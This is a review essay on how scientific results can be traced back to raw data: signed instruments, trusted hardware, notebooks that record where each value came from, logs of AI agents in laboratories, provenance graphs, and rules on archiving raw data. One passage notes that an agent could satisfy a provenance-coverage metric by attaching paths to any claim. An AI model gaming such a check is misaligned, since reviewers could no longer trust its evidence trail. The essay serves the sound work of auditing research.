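According to Hackaday's March 2025 report, *Making A PCR Machine Crypto Sign Its Results*, a hardware security module signs the data. Heyd and Halili write in one passage of their project page that a module made by Zymbit does the signing, and in another that it will do so "soon". The difference matters because someone who takes over the host computer could copy a key stored in its ordinary software. Heyd and Halili also call the setup a trusted execution environment (TEE), but the protections they list are secure start-up, restricted accounts and seals, and they don't mention encrypted memory.

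The largest gap, which they acknowledge, is that the system cannot stop someone from swapping a sample before the test. It is meant for supervised laboratories that already keep track of their samples. They also explicitly assume that a user cannot tamper with the results inside the locked-down copy of Windows. They plan to harden that copy, check results against what enters the machine, and add their own certificate authority, which could assure a stranger that a public key belongs to this instrument. They hope that later versions will verify sample IDs and record the procedure.

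One of the Hacker News commenters also noticed that the machine could still sign data after its seal was broken. Sandia's enclosure destroys the key when the seal is broken, but this machine would go on producing valid signatures until somebody noticed the damaged resin. *Security Printing and Seals*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, gives utility meters as a familiar example of seals that protect a device from its user. A utility company can send staff to inspect the meter, but nobody has a duty to visit a university's PCR machine.

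Another commenter, who maintains open-source software for controlling newer PCR machines, said that the models they knew calculate their output from camera images and usually don't keep the images. Signing the output file of such a machine would not protect the images, which are strictly the raw data. The same commenter thought that fraud was more likely during the setup of an experiment or the processing of its data than at the instrument. Signing can't help with the setup, but it can help with the processing, because a reader who has the signed file can repeat the analysis and check whether it gives the published number.

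### Sensors, datasets and code

Protection can also start closer to the physical world, and for much less money. In *A decentralized method for making sensor measurements tamper-proof*, Wortner, Schubotz and colleagues (2019) built a device around a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, with sensors for vibration, electric current and temperature. The parts cost about 71 euros and took an hour to assemble. The software collects readings until a set time has passed or it has about 256 kilobytes. It then hashes the batch and sends the hash to a timestamping service, which records it on Bitcoin's blockchain, a public ledger that is extremely hard to rewrite. Each hash after the first also covers a reference to the previous batch.

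The device doesn't sign its data. Wortner and colleagues thought this unnecessary because the owner's account with the timestamping service identifies who created the dataset. But the account identifies the owner, not the sensor, and readers have to trust the service's identification. The researchers acknowledge that someone could record data, alter them, and then timestamp them as new. They knew of no way to establish from data alone that a single source is trustworthy, so they rely on many unconnected people measuring the same thing and expect the errors of a few bad sensors to average out. That could work for outdoor temperatures, but the Tokyo microscope had only one diamond. Saito (2025), in *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain*, proposes tamper-evident devices that periodically sign their own readings.

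A signature is of little use unless readers know whose key made it, since anyone can generate a key. In *Certifying Provenance of Scientific Datasets with Self-sovereign Identity and Verifiable Credentials*, Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2020) have a known institution vouch for the data. In their example, a university signs a credential, a short document containing a dataset's hash and a claim about it, such as that the researchers obtained the data ethically. A reader finds the university's public key through its official website, checks the signature, and compares the hash with that of the downloaded file.

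An ordinary signed document would keep circulating even if the university later found that the claim was false, so in the fuller version of the design, software represents the dataset online and shows on request that nobody has revoked the credential. Barclay and colleagues built a working prototype on a commercial platform. They state that anyone who relies on a credential has to trust its issuer, which here is the employer of the scientist who produced the data. However, an institution can certify facts that no sensor could detect, such as that outside specialists have reviewed the dataset.

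Li would use trusted hardware at the other end of the chain, where code turns data into published numbers. Some journals have data editors who rerun authors' code to check that it gives the results in the paper. Under Li's proposal, authors would instead run the code inside a TEE in a commercial data centre and send the journal the attestation, which contains a hash of the code. Anyone could check the attestation in milliseconds. Authors would not have to show confidential data to the journal, which would be a real gain because journals routinely exempt papers that use such data from checking.

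To test the idea, Li's team collected 352 code packages from one volume of *Management Science* and asked high school students who had never used a TEE to rerun a first batch. A run cost $1.35 on average on Microsoft's cloud and $1.80 on Google's, and the trusted hardware typically added 7 to 12% in overhead. Li reports that 95% of the packages ran at the first attempt on Microsoft's cloud and 68% on Google's. The difference is much smaller among the runs listed individually, where 10 of 14 succeeded on Microsoft's cloud and 15 of 20 on Google's, so the percentages presumably include unlisted runs. Most failures were caused by missing software or data, not the TEE.

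The economic model in the same paper overstates how well proofs deter manipulation. In the model, a manipulated package has almost no chance of obtaining a valid proof, so any penalty at all would deter manipulation. But the proof shows only that a particular program ran and gave a particular output. The program may have run correctly on invented data, and Li concedes that the hardware can't check whether the code follows the method described in the paper. *Epsilon*, a research platform on Monash University's website, goes a little further, because its trusted hardware signs hashes of the code, the data and the output together with the time. If an instrument had already signed that dataset, a reader could trace the published number back to the raw file.

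Li prefers the cloud to the author's own computer because a sophisticated author might manipulate hardware they control. A spectrometer can't move to the cloud, so its signing hardware has to sit for years in the same building as the people and agents it is supposed to check. Arms-control researchers are still working on that problem. *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that future treaties will need ways to authenticate the measuring equipment itself, and proposes a challenge-and-response test that would examine several of a system's components at once.

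### A protocol for agents

Unlike these designs, the protocol in *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is specifically for AI agents that operate instruments. Every result must include its units, its uncertainty and the calibration behind it, along with the time, the instrument's firmware and a hash of the exact settings. An instrument whose calibration has expired must reject the task. When an agent accepts a proposed measurement, it signs that decision with its own identity, so a reader can tell who or what ordered the run. That would help with the attribution problem in regulated audit trails. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes signed logs for an earlier stage, when AI software designs a biological sequence.

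Zhu and colleagues have published only a specification and have not tested the benefits they argue for. Under their specification, the laboratory's own authority signs the results, so an outside agent could detect a change made after a result left the laboratory, but not one the laboratory made before signing. They also acknowledge that no protocol can constrain an instrument's control software if an attacker has compromised it.

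| Design | Links it covers | Who holds the signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Signed PCR machine | Raw file, from the moment the vendor's program exports it | The host computer or a sealed module |
| Wortner and colleagues | Raw file, from the moment of hashing | Nobody, as the data are unsigned |
| Barclay and colleagues | Raw file or any later dataset | The institution that publishes the data |
| Li | Extracted number, from whatever data the author supplies | The trusted hardware, which the chip maker certifies |
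| Zhu and colleagues | Instrument run and raw file, with some records of the sample | The laboratory |

None of the five covers the published claim. Only Zhu and colleagues try to cover the sample, by including an error code for samples whose history the system cannot verify.

### What instrument makers sell

Laboratories can already buy instruments whose software makes digital signatures, but these signatures usually belong to a person. The NanoDrop Ultra is a small spectrophotometer, which measures how much light a sample absorbs. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *NanoDrop Ultra & SciVault 2 21 CFR Part 11 Compliance* describes its optional signatures, which are based on the user's login and password. Such signatures don't show that the file came from the instrument unchanged, and an agent that holds a scientist's password could presumably sign as that scientist. BMG LABTECH's *Software Manual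 Omega 5.10 Part IV* (2018) describes a similar function for signing measurement records and verifying the signatures.

Thermo Fisher Scientific also sells a data platform, Ardia, that periodically checks whether raw files have changed since the instrument acquired them. This is closer to what advocates of signing want, but the laboratory's own administrators can turn the checks off.

Signing on the device itself is more common outside the laboratory. *Evaluation of the Geotech Smart24 data acquisition system* (Hart, 2008) describes tests of a commercial recorder with a cryptographic card that signed its data. Red Lion's *Digital Signatures for Data Log Validation* (2015) explains how the company's industrial control panels sign their log files, in enough detail for outsiders to write their own checking software. Leica Geosystems' RTC360 laser scanner can secure its scans so that anyone importing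 them later can verify that nobody has manipulated them. No maker of laboratory analysers appears to ship a machine that signs every result with its own key as standard, although the maintainer of the PCR software recalled that some PCR machines already offer on-board signing.

One reader of the Hackaday article thought manufacturers were best placed to do this. Another was happy for them to build in the mechanism but did not want them to hold the keys.

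### Instruments used in ways nobody foresaw

Researchers often use instruments for purposes their makers never intended, and a locked machine makes this harder. The maintainer of the PCR software uses PCR machines mainly for experiments that have nothing to do with PCR. Most of that work would be impossible on Heyd and Halili's version, because the vendor's program doesn't support it. A clinic that runs the same test all day can accept that restriction, but the maintainer argued in the Hacker News discussion that "research equipment cannot be heavily constrained".

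The conflict is sharper in autonomous laboratories. In the quantum-spin laboratory, the experimentalist agent wrote the control software itself, which a locked machine would have prevented. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want instruments to attach provenance to their output, but they also prioritize modular, reconfigurable hardware. Each time a sealed instrument was reconfigured, its seals would have to be broken and someone trustworthy found to replace them.

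This objection is good against the signed PCR machine but weaker against signing in general. Attestation can identify an unfamiliar program without forbidding it. A laboratory could run control code that its agent had written that morning, and the record would contain the code's hash. Readers would have to study the code instead of recognising a vendor's standard release, which is more work for them but leaves researchers free to use their own code. Leica's import software accepts both signed and unsigned scans. A laboratory could similarly run an instrument with or without signing and offer the stronger evidence when it had it, though this would give it a convenient excuse for not having signed data behind a result that people doubted.

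The signature could also cover only the detector's first output and leave everything after that open to change. In Tokyo this would mean signing the photon counts as they arrived and letting the agents analyse them freely. But people assembled that apparatus themselves, so no manufacturer could vouch for the whole of it. The maker of the photon counter could vouch for the counts but not for the source of the light.

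## The case for notebooks and agent logs that trace every number

Even if the photon counter in Tokyo had signed every count, the signed files would not contain the published result, and a sceptic would still need to know how the agents calculated it from the counts. Advocates of better notebooks think laboratories lose track of most results between the raw file and the reported number. They want laboratories to store every number with its history: the file it came from, the version of the software that extracted it, and the decisions behind it, such as which curve fit somebody accepted.

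*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks, meaning files that combine code with its results. The researchers could still install the software that every notebook listed, but only 1,203 notebooks ran to the end without an error, and only 879 gave the original result. The scientists who wrote them had published their code, and presumably very few were dishonest, but they hadn't recorded enough for somebody else to repeat the calculation.

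An electronic lab notebook (ELN), software that stores experimental records, files and values in place of a paper notebook, ought to prevent this in a laboratory. Most ELNs keep the instrument's file and the number on the same page, but that doesn't show which file the number came from.

### An audit of 26 typed numbers

In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (October 2026), Penkov and Shen examined the records in their own notebook, APS ELN. It serves a single materials laboratory, where language-model agents write in it alongside people. Between March and October it logged 7,710 writes. Agents made 2,043 of them, or 26%, though 269 came from a single batch that copied old results from an earlier system.

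The notebook arranges each project as a tree, with the process that made a sample at the root, the sample below it, and measurements and their files below that. Penkov and Shen traced eight studies through this tree, six recorded by people and two by agents. For each stored number, they ran the notebook's file-reading plugins on the files attached to the same study and checked whether any plugin reproduced it.

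The tree had mostly kept each file with the right sample, but nothing linked the numbers to the files. People had typed in 26 values across the six studies. Thirteen matched a plugin's output, four differed from it, and nine couldn't be compared because no plugin had extracted that quantity from any attached file. Several of the nine were film thicknesses, which the plugin for that instrument couldn't extract, so the lack of a counterpart doesn't mean that somebody invented the number. But nearly a quarter of the 17 values that Penkov and Shen could compare differed from the plugin's output, and even for the 13 matches, nothing showed which file the value had come from.

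In one study, a coating had a recorded thickness of 319.4 metres. In another, somebody had entered a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, while the plugin read 8.97 from the stored file. The difference could have come from a modified file, a new version of the plugin, or a different choice of which dents in the surface to include. It was impossible to tell which from the database, partly because 62% of its files had no hash. In a third study, the page for an X-ray measurement held two curve fits, one labelled with another specimen's code, and did not show which fit had been accepted.

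The agents failed differently, by storing no results as values. They did write the source file, the job number and the accepted fit into their notes for every result they reported, and every one that Penkov and Shen spot-checked was right. But in one study the agent entered 14 input settings and no outcomes, and in the other the software created 79 pages and attached 397 files without storing any values. A person could follow these notes one at a time, but a program couldn't search or recheck the numbers. This failure is fairly encouraging, since the agents had supplied the information and only lacked a proper place to put it.

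### Binding a number to its file

The redesigned notebook gives every value a source record. If a plugin extracted the number, the record lists the file, the plugin, its version and the quantity it read. The record labels a number manual if a person typed it or edited a plugin's value. Older values without a record stay "unknown", because nobody can reliably reconstruct their history.

The same file and plugin version can give different numbers, depending on what the analyst selects. To measure the thickness of a coating, for example, an analyst draws one rectangle on the bare surface and another on the coating, and the software calculates the difference in height. Penkov and Shen found that moving the rectangles could give anything from 230 to 770 nanometres. The notebook therefore stores the value with an analysis snapshot, which contains the exact rectangles, the file's hash and the software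 versions. For a hardness test, the snapshot lists the dents the analyst included, and for a friction test, it gives the range of cycles the software averaged.

Other numbers combine several files. The wear rate of a coating is the volume that a sliding ball removes, divided by the force on the ball and the distance it slides. The volume is the cross-sectional area of the worn track, A, times the length of one stroke. In N cycles the ball goes back and forth N times, so it travels 2N stroke lengths. The stroke length cancels, which leaves

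K = A / (2FN)

where F is the force. In the study that Penkov and Shen used as a test, the three measured areas were 6.20, 5.53 and 6.21 thousandths of a square millimetre, with a mean of 5.98. The force was 9.81 newtons and the ball made 1,000 cycles, so

K = 5.98 × 10⁻³ / (2 × 9.81 × 1,000) = 3.05 × 10⁻⁷ mm³/(N·mm)

The agent chooses the inputs, and the notebook's server does this arithmetic. The server applies a registered formula and stores the formula's version, the identity of every input and the value each one had at the time. If somebody later changed the middle area from 5.53 to 5.93, the wear rate should become 3.12 × 10⁻⁷, and the notebook would flag both the altered input and the outdated result.

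A drift check reruns each plugin on the stored file with the same rectangles or cycles, recalculates each formula, and reports any difference. With a snapshot, the check could have shown whether the puzzling hardness value came from a modified file or from a changed selection or plugin.

Penkov and Shen tested the redesign on two new studies, of an X-ray mirror coating and a wear-resistant coating. Agents recorded both from raw instrument files and were told to take every value from a plugin or a server formula. They stored 46 values, 45 of them extracted and one, the wear rate, calculated. All 46 passed the drift check, as expected, since running the same plugin twice on the same file should give the same answer. A separate script that read the raw files without the plugins was a better test. It closely reproduced 44 values and came within 4% on the friction coefficient and 10% on one coating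 thickness, where it used a cruder method to choose which data to include.

The paper overstates its results when it says that the new design closed every gap the audit had found. It also says that the notebook still has no dedicated field for recording which of several fits the scientists accepted, and that in the new X-ray study the notebook has no link between the fit and the scan behind it. The new check for implausible error bars would miss the 319.4-metre coating unless an administrator also set a maximum thickness.

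Caution is also warranted because the audit covers only one laboratory, and nobody has yet used the redesigned notebook for months of ordinary work. Penkov owns the company that develops the notebook. A language-model agent compiled the audit's statistics and matched the 26 values to the files, although Penkov checked each of those matches. The notebook uses MD5, an old hash function that will catch accidental damage but is a poor choice against fraud, because cryptographers can construct two different files with the same hash.

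### Five other notebooks

Penkov and Shen also looked for the same features in five established systems. They searched the documentation and source code but did not install the systems, so they may have missed something.

| System | What a stored number links to | Version of the extracting software | Earlier numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| eLabFTW | No file | Not found | Logs only the new value |
| RSpace | No file | Not found | Keeps a revision at each save |
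| openBIS | A dataset, which may contain several files | Not found | Logs each change |
| NOMAD | An upload, with its main file | Version of the whole platform | Keeps none |
| Chemotion | No file | Not found | Keeps full revisions |
| APS ELN | One file | Recorded for each value | Keeps none |

None of the five links an individual number to both its file and the version of the software that extracted it. NOMAD comes closest, but if its developers fixed one file parser without changing the platform's version number, its records would not show the fix.

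APS ELN does badly in the last column. When someone changes a value, the new number overwrites the old one, and the log records only that a change occurred, when, and from which account. Part 11 would not allow that in a regulated laboratory. The drift check makes this less serious for numbers that a plugin can extract again, but not for typed ones.

### Agents using people's accounts

The agents in this laboratory did all their writing under two accounts, Penkov's own and a dedicated agent account. An experimental agent shared the second with a separate program that wrote up its sessions. The notebook marks entries that arrive through the agents' interface, so Penkov and Shen could separate them from typed ones. Speed alone would probably have been enough to tell them apart, because agents writing under Penkov's account typically made an entry every second, while people took between 9 and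 23 seconds.

Marking an entry "software" doesn't identify which agent made it, let alone which version of which model. Regulators had the same problem with the "who" column of an audit trail. It has now appeared in an actual laboratory, and none of the changes in the redesign addresses it. The source record makes the agent's identity less important for some numbers, since anybody can rerun a plugin without knowing who ran it first. Identity matters more when someone had to choose where to draw the rectangles, because a reader may reasonably want to know whether a scientist or a program drew them.

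K-Dense BYOK, a free research assistant that Brueckner and colleagues developed at the company K-Dense, logs which model was in use at every step. But the agent runs its commands under the researcher's user account, with the same permissions, so the operating system can't treat the agent and the researcher differently.

### Fifty hours of transcripts

When the choice behind a number matters, a laboratory can try to record the discussion that led to that choice. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, kept every message from three experiments at the National Synchrotron Light Source II, an intense X-ray source at Brookhaven National Laboratory. In more than 50 hours, agents mapped how tiny rods pack in thin films. One scientist gave instructions, mostly to a lead agent, which passed tasks to four others. Those four operated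 the beamline, analysed the scattering patterns, chose where to measure next and reported the results.

Afterwards, an auditing agent went through the transcripts and labelled each message as an idea, decision, finding, correction or something else, without seeing who had sent it. It then listed the separate contributions within the messages and linked related ones, such as a decision and the earlier idea it was based on. It was also meant to link each correction to the original error. The transcripts included the agents' code edits, with the old and new text, so the auditor could sometimes trace an idea through a decision and an edit to a measured result.

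In one such chain, the scientist noticed an extra peak in measurement 460. The lead agent asked the analysis agent to compare it with neighbouring measurements. The analysis agent's first script missed the peak, but the agent saw it in the plot and wrote a second script that located it. The peak then guided the search for the edge of an unusual region in the film. An ordinary instrument log would have recorded only that the beamline started measuring in different places.

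The scientist sent 16 to 19% of the messages in each experiment and wrote less than 1% of the text. Even so, when one participant proposed an idea and another decided on it, the scientist made the decision slightly more than half the time. Between 44 and 52% of all decisions drew on somebody else's idea or evidence. The auditor also found 392 corrections. In 59 to 68% of them, more than one participant made, noticed or fixed the error. The lead agent introduced the most errors. It also caught two of the scientist's mistakes, a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

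All these figures depend on language models as raters. The auditor ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which labelled each item twice with differently worded instructions and used further passes to settle disagreements. Its two sets of labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a sample of 60 messages that included many difficult ones, two people agreed with the model much less, at 0.44 and 0.48. They agreed with each other at only 0.47, so the categories themselves seem to be hard to apply. The model also found interpretation or judgment more often than the two people did, in 90% of one sample of messages compared with their 65% and 49%.

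Luthra and colleagues then checked whole chains, counting a chain as correct only if every link and every name was right. People confirmed 26 of 34 randomly chosen chains. Two OpenAI models confirmed between 79 and 87% of a much larger set. When the researchers kept only the chains that both models accepted, the share of decisions drawing on others fell to between 37 and 46%, and the share of corrections involving several participants hardly changed.

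That is good enough for describing how a team divides its work, but less useful for custody, where a reader usually cares about one particular number. If roughly one chain in five contains a mistake, nobody should blame a participant for an error on the auditor's word alone, and Luthra and colleagues say that their findings rest on the overall shares. Someone could settle a particular case by reading the transcripts, but few outsiders can do so now, because the researchers have published only an excerpt of the audit from one experiment and will share the rest on request if the facility's security policy allows it.

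The argument for keeping transcripts from the start is still strong. Luthra and colleagues cite a study in which researchers went back through a microscope's event records and could not fully work out why its operators had made their choices.

### Provenance as a graph

A notebook that links values to files, and files to samples, already contains a simple graph. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, provides a common vocabulary for such graphs in any field. *Pollard* (2026) summarises PROV as describing entities, activities, agents and the derivations that connect them. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a number. An activity is something that happens to entities over time. An agent is the person, organization or program responsible for an activity.

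In the wear-rate example, the three areas, the force and the cycle count are entities. The calculation is an activity that used them and generated another entity, the wear rate. The server that ran the formula is an agent. Each area came from another activity, in which a plugin read a file. Anyone can follow the links from the wear rate, 3.05 × 10⁻⁷, back to the surface scan files. PROV lets other laboratories' software read this history, but following the standard doesn't guarantee that the history is true.

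It helps if the software that records the graph also runs the work. AiiDA, an open-source system for managing scientific computations, does both. *AiiDA 1.0, a scalable computational infrastructure for automated reproducible workflows* (Huber, Zoupanos and colleagues, 2020) describes how it was designed to store the full history automatically while handling tens of thousands of processes an hour. Its graph is directed and acyclic, meaning that following the arrows from a result never leads back to that result. *Open-Science Platform for Computational Materials Science* (2021) notes that the graph also includes the programs that AiiDA used. Different kinds of arrow show what produced each piece of data and which workflow started each calculation. *Novel fast Li-ion conductors for solid-state electrolytes from first-principles* (2026) uses both kinds in its graph for a single lithium compound.

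AiiDA was built for simulations, but Kraus, Bainglass and colleagues connected it to ordinary battery-testing equipment in *A bridge between trust and control* (2023). At Empa, a Swiss federal laboratory, a robot assembles up to 36 battery cells at a time, and the equipment then charges and discharges them, often for months. *Accelerating discovery across scientific disciplines through reproducible workflows with AiiDAlab* (Yakutovich, Hollas and colleagues, 2025) describes how scientists choose the cells and test conditions in an app. AiiDA then sends the job to the equipment, monitors it and stores the results with their history. Because the same instruction starts the test and creates the record, nobody has to remember which settings a cell received.

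This arrangement takes work to extend because battery testers have no widely adopted standard interface, so each class of machine needs its own software. Yakutovich and colleagues have also linked AiiDA to the openBIS notebook, so a scientist can send a molecule from the notebook's inventory to a simulation and store the result there with its full history. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) describes linked robotic laboratories in Cambridge and Singapore that share one graph of data and materials, which grows as the agents work.

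### From recorded steps to supported claims

A paper can contain an unsupported claim even when there is a complete graph of what ran. The software described in *Pollard* records every action an agent takes, as well as those the software blocks, but does not judge whether the results support a claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes the execution of a run from the evidence for its conclusions. A successful outcome can hide this difference. In experiments reported in *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), different versions of a workflow reached the same final state but differed in which evidence they had accepted and whether anything had independently confirmed that the work was complete.

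Several proposals from 2026 would therefore organize the record around what an agent produces instead of what it does. In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) at Argonne National Laboratory propose giving every draft, table, sample, measurement and scientific claim its own permanent identity. Each claim would link to its evidence, down to the exact table entry, and carry a verdict from the person or system that checked it.

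In one example, an agent's draft reports a score of 87.4. The system extracts the sentence as a claim and links it to the results table, where the score is 84.7. A checking program then marks the claim as failed and records both scores and the program's version number. If the agent corrects the draft, the old claim and its failure stay in the log. A reviewer could retrieve every unsupported claim in the final paper without reading thousands of model calls.

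The Argonne proposal might help physical laboratories in cases like the A-Lab dispute over what counted as a new material. A claim of novelty would link to the sample, its X-ray file, the materials it was compared with and the rule for calling something new. Critics could then see whether they disagreed with the measurement or the rule. Yin and colleagues acknowledge limits, including that a log can accurately record a bad rule. They have not tested whether reviewers would work faster with such records, and every field would have to decide how finely to divide its work into separate objects. The records could be exported to PROV, though some information about claims would need extra fields.

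Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, focus on agents that search the literature and write reports. They say that research is auditable only if checking it takes far less effort than producing it, without rerunning the experiments. They propose four measures:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim.
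- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim.

Their example is a report with three claims and four sources. Only one claim has a complete path, so coverage is 0.33. Only one of the four citations supports its claim, so soundness is 0.25. The report leaves out both conflicts among its sources, so transparency is zero.

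Coverage is easy to compute, but an agent can easily satisfy it by attaching a path to anything. Soundness is closer to what readers want, but in this example it depends on software that scores how strongly one text implies another, and that software may be wrong. Rasheed and colleagues argue that better models won't make all this unnecessary, because readers need to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is correct. That seems right, since a correct number without a source is hard to reuse and readers can't tell it from an incorrect one.

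### When the graph and the run differ

As the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* pointed out, the steps in any of these records may not be the steps that ran. In the beamline study, for example, the scientist set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres and the lead agent confirmed it, so a record of the configuration would have shown 0.01. The scientist then noticed in a plot that the measured points still lay on a grid with a spacing of 0.05 millimetres. Another agent found that the code wasn't applying the setting properly, so the mismatch had arisen without anyone lying or altering a file.

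Some provenance graphs are also created after the experiment. The data accompanying *A bridge between trust and control* include an archive whose provenance the researchers generated from the raw results of other battery software. They label it clearly, and importing old data is a sensible feature. But a reader should trust such a graph less than one that AiiDA created while running the test, and the two can look much alike.

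Brueckner and colleagues deal with this by keeping the agent away from the log. Their agent writes a notebook of its reasoning, while the application separately records which files each action reads and writes, along with their hashes. The application labels a link "observed" if it detected the change directly, "inferred" if two actions overlapped and either might have caused the change, and "declared" if the only evidence is the agent's word. These labels show readers how well each link is supported, and the application never upgrades a declared link later.

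Brueckner and colleagues list the large gaps that remain in the observed record. The log omits software library versions and random seeds, so readers often can't work out from it how to repeat a step. It records which files a command changed but not what the command did internally, and it doesn't yet cover work on remote computers. The agent has no tool for writing to the log, but it runs with the researcher's permissions, so keeping it separate from the log depends more on the application than on the operating system.

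The drift check in APS ELN doesn't require anyone to trust the graph. If an agent names the wrong file as the source of a number, running the plugin on that file will usually give a different number. But the notebook computes a file's hash when somebody uploads it, so a file from the wrong specimen, or one altered before upload, would pass every later check.

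## The case for compulsory archiving of raw data

Supporters of compulsory archiving want laboratories to deposit their raw files in a public archive by the day of publication, so that nobody has to ask for them. They think outsiders can't really test a result if they have to request the data or work without it, however good the laboratory's internal controls are. Even a notebook that can recompute every number helps only the people who can open it. Outsiders have to ask for most of the Brookhaven transcripts, and the agents that refereed the Tokyo paper did so without the photon counts.

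Part of the argument is that a raw file is much harder to invent than a result. Anyone could type the single number from the Tokyo experiment, but faking thousands of records with the noise of a real detector is harder. Few people inventing data would think to include the jump that the room lights caused in the first run. Outsiders can look for this sort of detail only if they have the files as well as the paper.

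People do check data when it is available. One group screened the images in 20,621 published papers and found problems in 3.8% of the papers, which was possible only because the images were in print. Outside chemists could dispute the A-Lab's claim to have made new materials because the laboratory had published its X-ray patterns.

Archiving raw data has to be compulsory because a laboratory with something to hide will opt out of a voluntary system.

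### What happened when an editor asked

In *No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa (2020) reports handling 180 manuscripts as editor-in-chief of the neuroscience journal *Molecular Brain* between early 2017 and September 2019, and sending 41 of them back with a request for raw data before review. These papers looked "too beautiful to be true", with very short error bars or enormous effects. Miyakawa asked for fairly ordinary things, such as the whole image of a western blot (a test that shows proteins as dark bands on a membrane).

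Of the 41 manuscripts, 21 were withdrawn and 20 were resubmitted. Miyakawa rejected 19 of the resubmitted manuscripts because the data were insufficient. Nine had supplied only part of the data or none, seven had data that did not match the results in the manuscript, and two contained duplicated or spliced images. The remaining manuscript went to review, and the journal accepted it.

Fourteen of the other 40 manuscripts later appeared elsewhere, 12 of them in journals that required or recommended that authors share raw data on request. Miyakawa requested the data for those 12. Ten authors never replied. One refused to share images of blots, saying the data had turned out to contain new information. The last sent data for one sample per condition, though the paper reported six.

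Miyakawa suspects that some of the data never existed. The counts can't establish that, and they can't be generalized to the other 139 manuscripts, because Miyakawa chose these 41 for looking wrong. The same letters also asked for exact p-values and corrections for multiple testing, which may have put some authors off. Miyakawa also guesses that over a quarter of all the submissions involved fabrication, but this rests on two casual Twitter polls, and readers can ignore it. The 12 follow-up requests are few but more useful, because they tested the arrangement most journals relied on, in which authors share their data after publication if somebody asks.

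A much larger test had a similar result. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share it on request. They received data for only 122 of the papers, or 6.8%. Most of the researchers who sent nothing were probably busy, had changed jobs or didn't want to answer a stranger's e-mail. But someone trying to check a result can't distinguish these cases from fraud, because they get no data in any of them.

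Since March 2020, *Molecular Brain* has required authors to deposit the data behind their conclusions before publication, including the numbers used for graphs and statistics, images of stained tissue, and uncropped blots. Editors can grant exceptions for legal or ethical reasons. Miyakawa admits that "raw" is hard to define. The public database of mouse behaviour run by Miyakawa's own group holds the numbers extracted from videos, but not the videos.

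### What the rules require in 2026

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds a large share of American biomedical research, and its data policy reaches more laboratories than any single journal's. NIH (2020) published the policy in October 2020 and put it into effect in January 2023. Under the policy, every applicant whose project will generate scientific data must submit a plan for managing and sharing them. The approved plan becomes a condition of the grant, and NIH can end the grant if the researchers don't follow the plan. Researchers must share their data by the time they publish or by the end of the award, whichever comes first.

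The NIH policy defines scientific data as material that the field accepts as good enough "to validate and replicate research findings". It includes data that never led to a paper, which is a strength because those data are the most likely to disappear. It excludes laboratory notebooks, preliminary analyses and physical specimens. It neither names nor excludes raw instrument files, so a field that normally shares processed tables can probably continue to do so. Many commenters on the draft wanted a stronger commitment to sharing, but NIH declined to create a uniform requirement to share all data.

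For applications due from 25 May this year, NIH (2026) replaced the narrative plan with a short form of mostly yes-or-no questions. Applicants state whether the data will remain available for at least as long as the repository or journal requires, so NIH sets no number of years itself. Existing grants will move to the form in fiscal year 2027, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026). Since 1 October, researchers have also been able to change an approved plan without permission if they report the change in their next progress report. This will spare honest laboratories some correspondence, but it also means that NIH may not learn of a delay in sharing until after it has happened.

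A second set of American rules applies once somebody alleges misconduct. The Department of Health and Human Services revised these rules, 42 CFR Part 93, in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), and all the new requirements have applied since 1 January 2026. When an allegation is credible enough for an inquiry, the university must promptly secure the research records.

The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Research Records* (2025), which is not binding, asks for unprocessed primary readings in their original files, rather than screenshots, along with their metadata (details such as dates and settings that software stores alongside the readings). It also suggests securing notebooks that give the order in which staff prepared samples. Ideally, a reviewer should be able to trace a disputed figure back to its source. No other American rule discussed here comes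 as close to covering the five links.

The guidance uses the phrase "chain of custody", but this chain begins when the university seizes the files and runs until seven years after the case ends. It can show that nobody altered a hard drive after the investigators took it, but not whether somebody altered it before then.

These provisions also don't require a laboratory to keep its raw files. Under eCFR's current text of Part 93, destroying records is evidence of misconduct if the accused researcher did it knowingly after learning of the allegation, and so is refusing to hand over records the researcher claims to have. Neither rule covers a researcher who never saved the files, although HHS says that investigators may still draw an adverse conclusion from other facts if appropriate. The regulation also covers only misconduct within six years of the allegation, with exceptions for danger to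 the public and for researchers who keep using the disputed work.

Part 93 fits AI agents badly. A finding of misconduct requires that somebody acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the investigation report has to name those responsible. If an agent invents a measurement, investigators would presumably have to show that a person was at least reckless in relying on it. HHS mentions only one kind of AI in explaining why it revised the rule, software for detecting falsified images. The integrity office is now drafting guidelines on generative AI. HHS (2026) says they will encourage researchers to disclose their use of it.

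The third American source is the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which President Trump signed in May 2025. In its guidance on the order, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) refers to raw data more explicitly than the NIH policy does, but it says only that agencies "should encourage" researchers to deposit raw data and code "where appropriate". It sets no retention period, and it mentions AI as a tool for checking compliance but not as a source of data.

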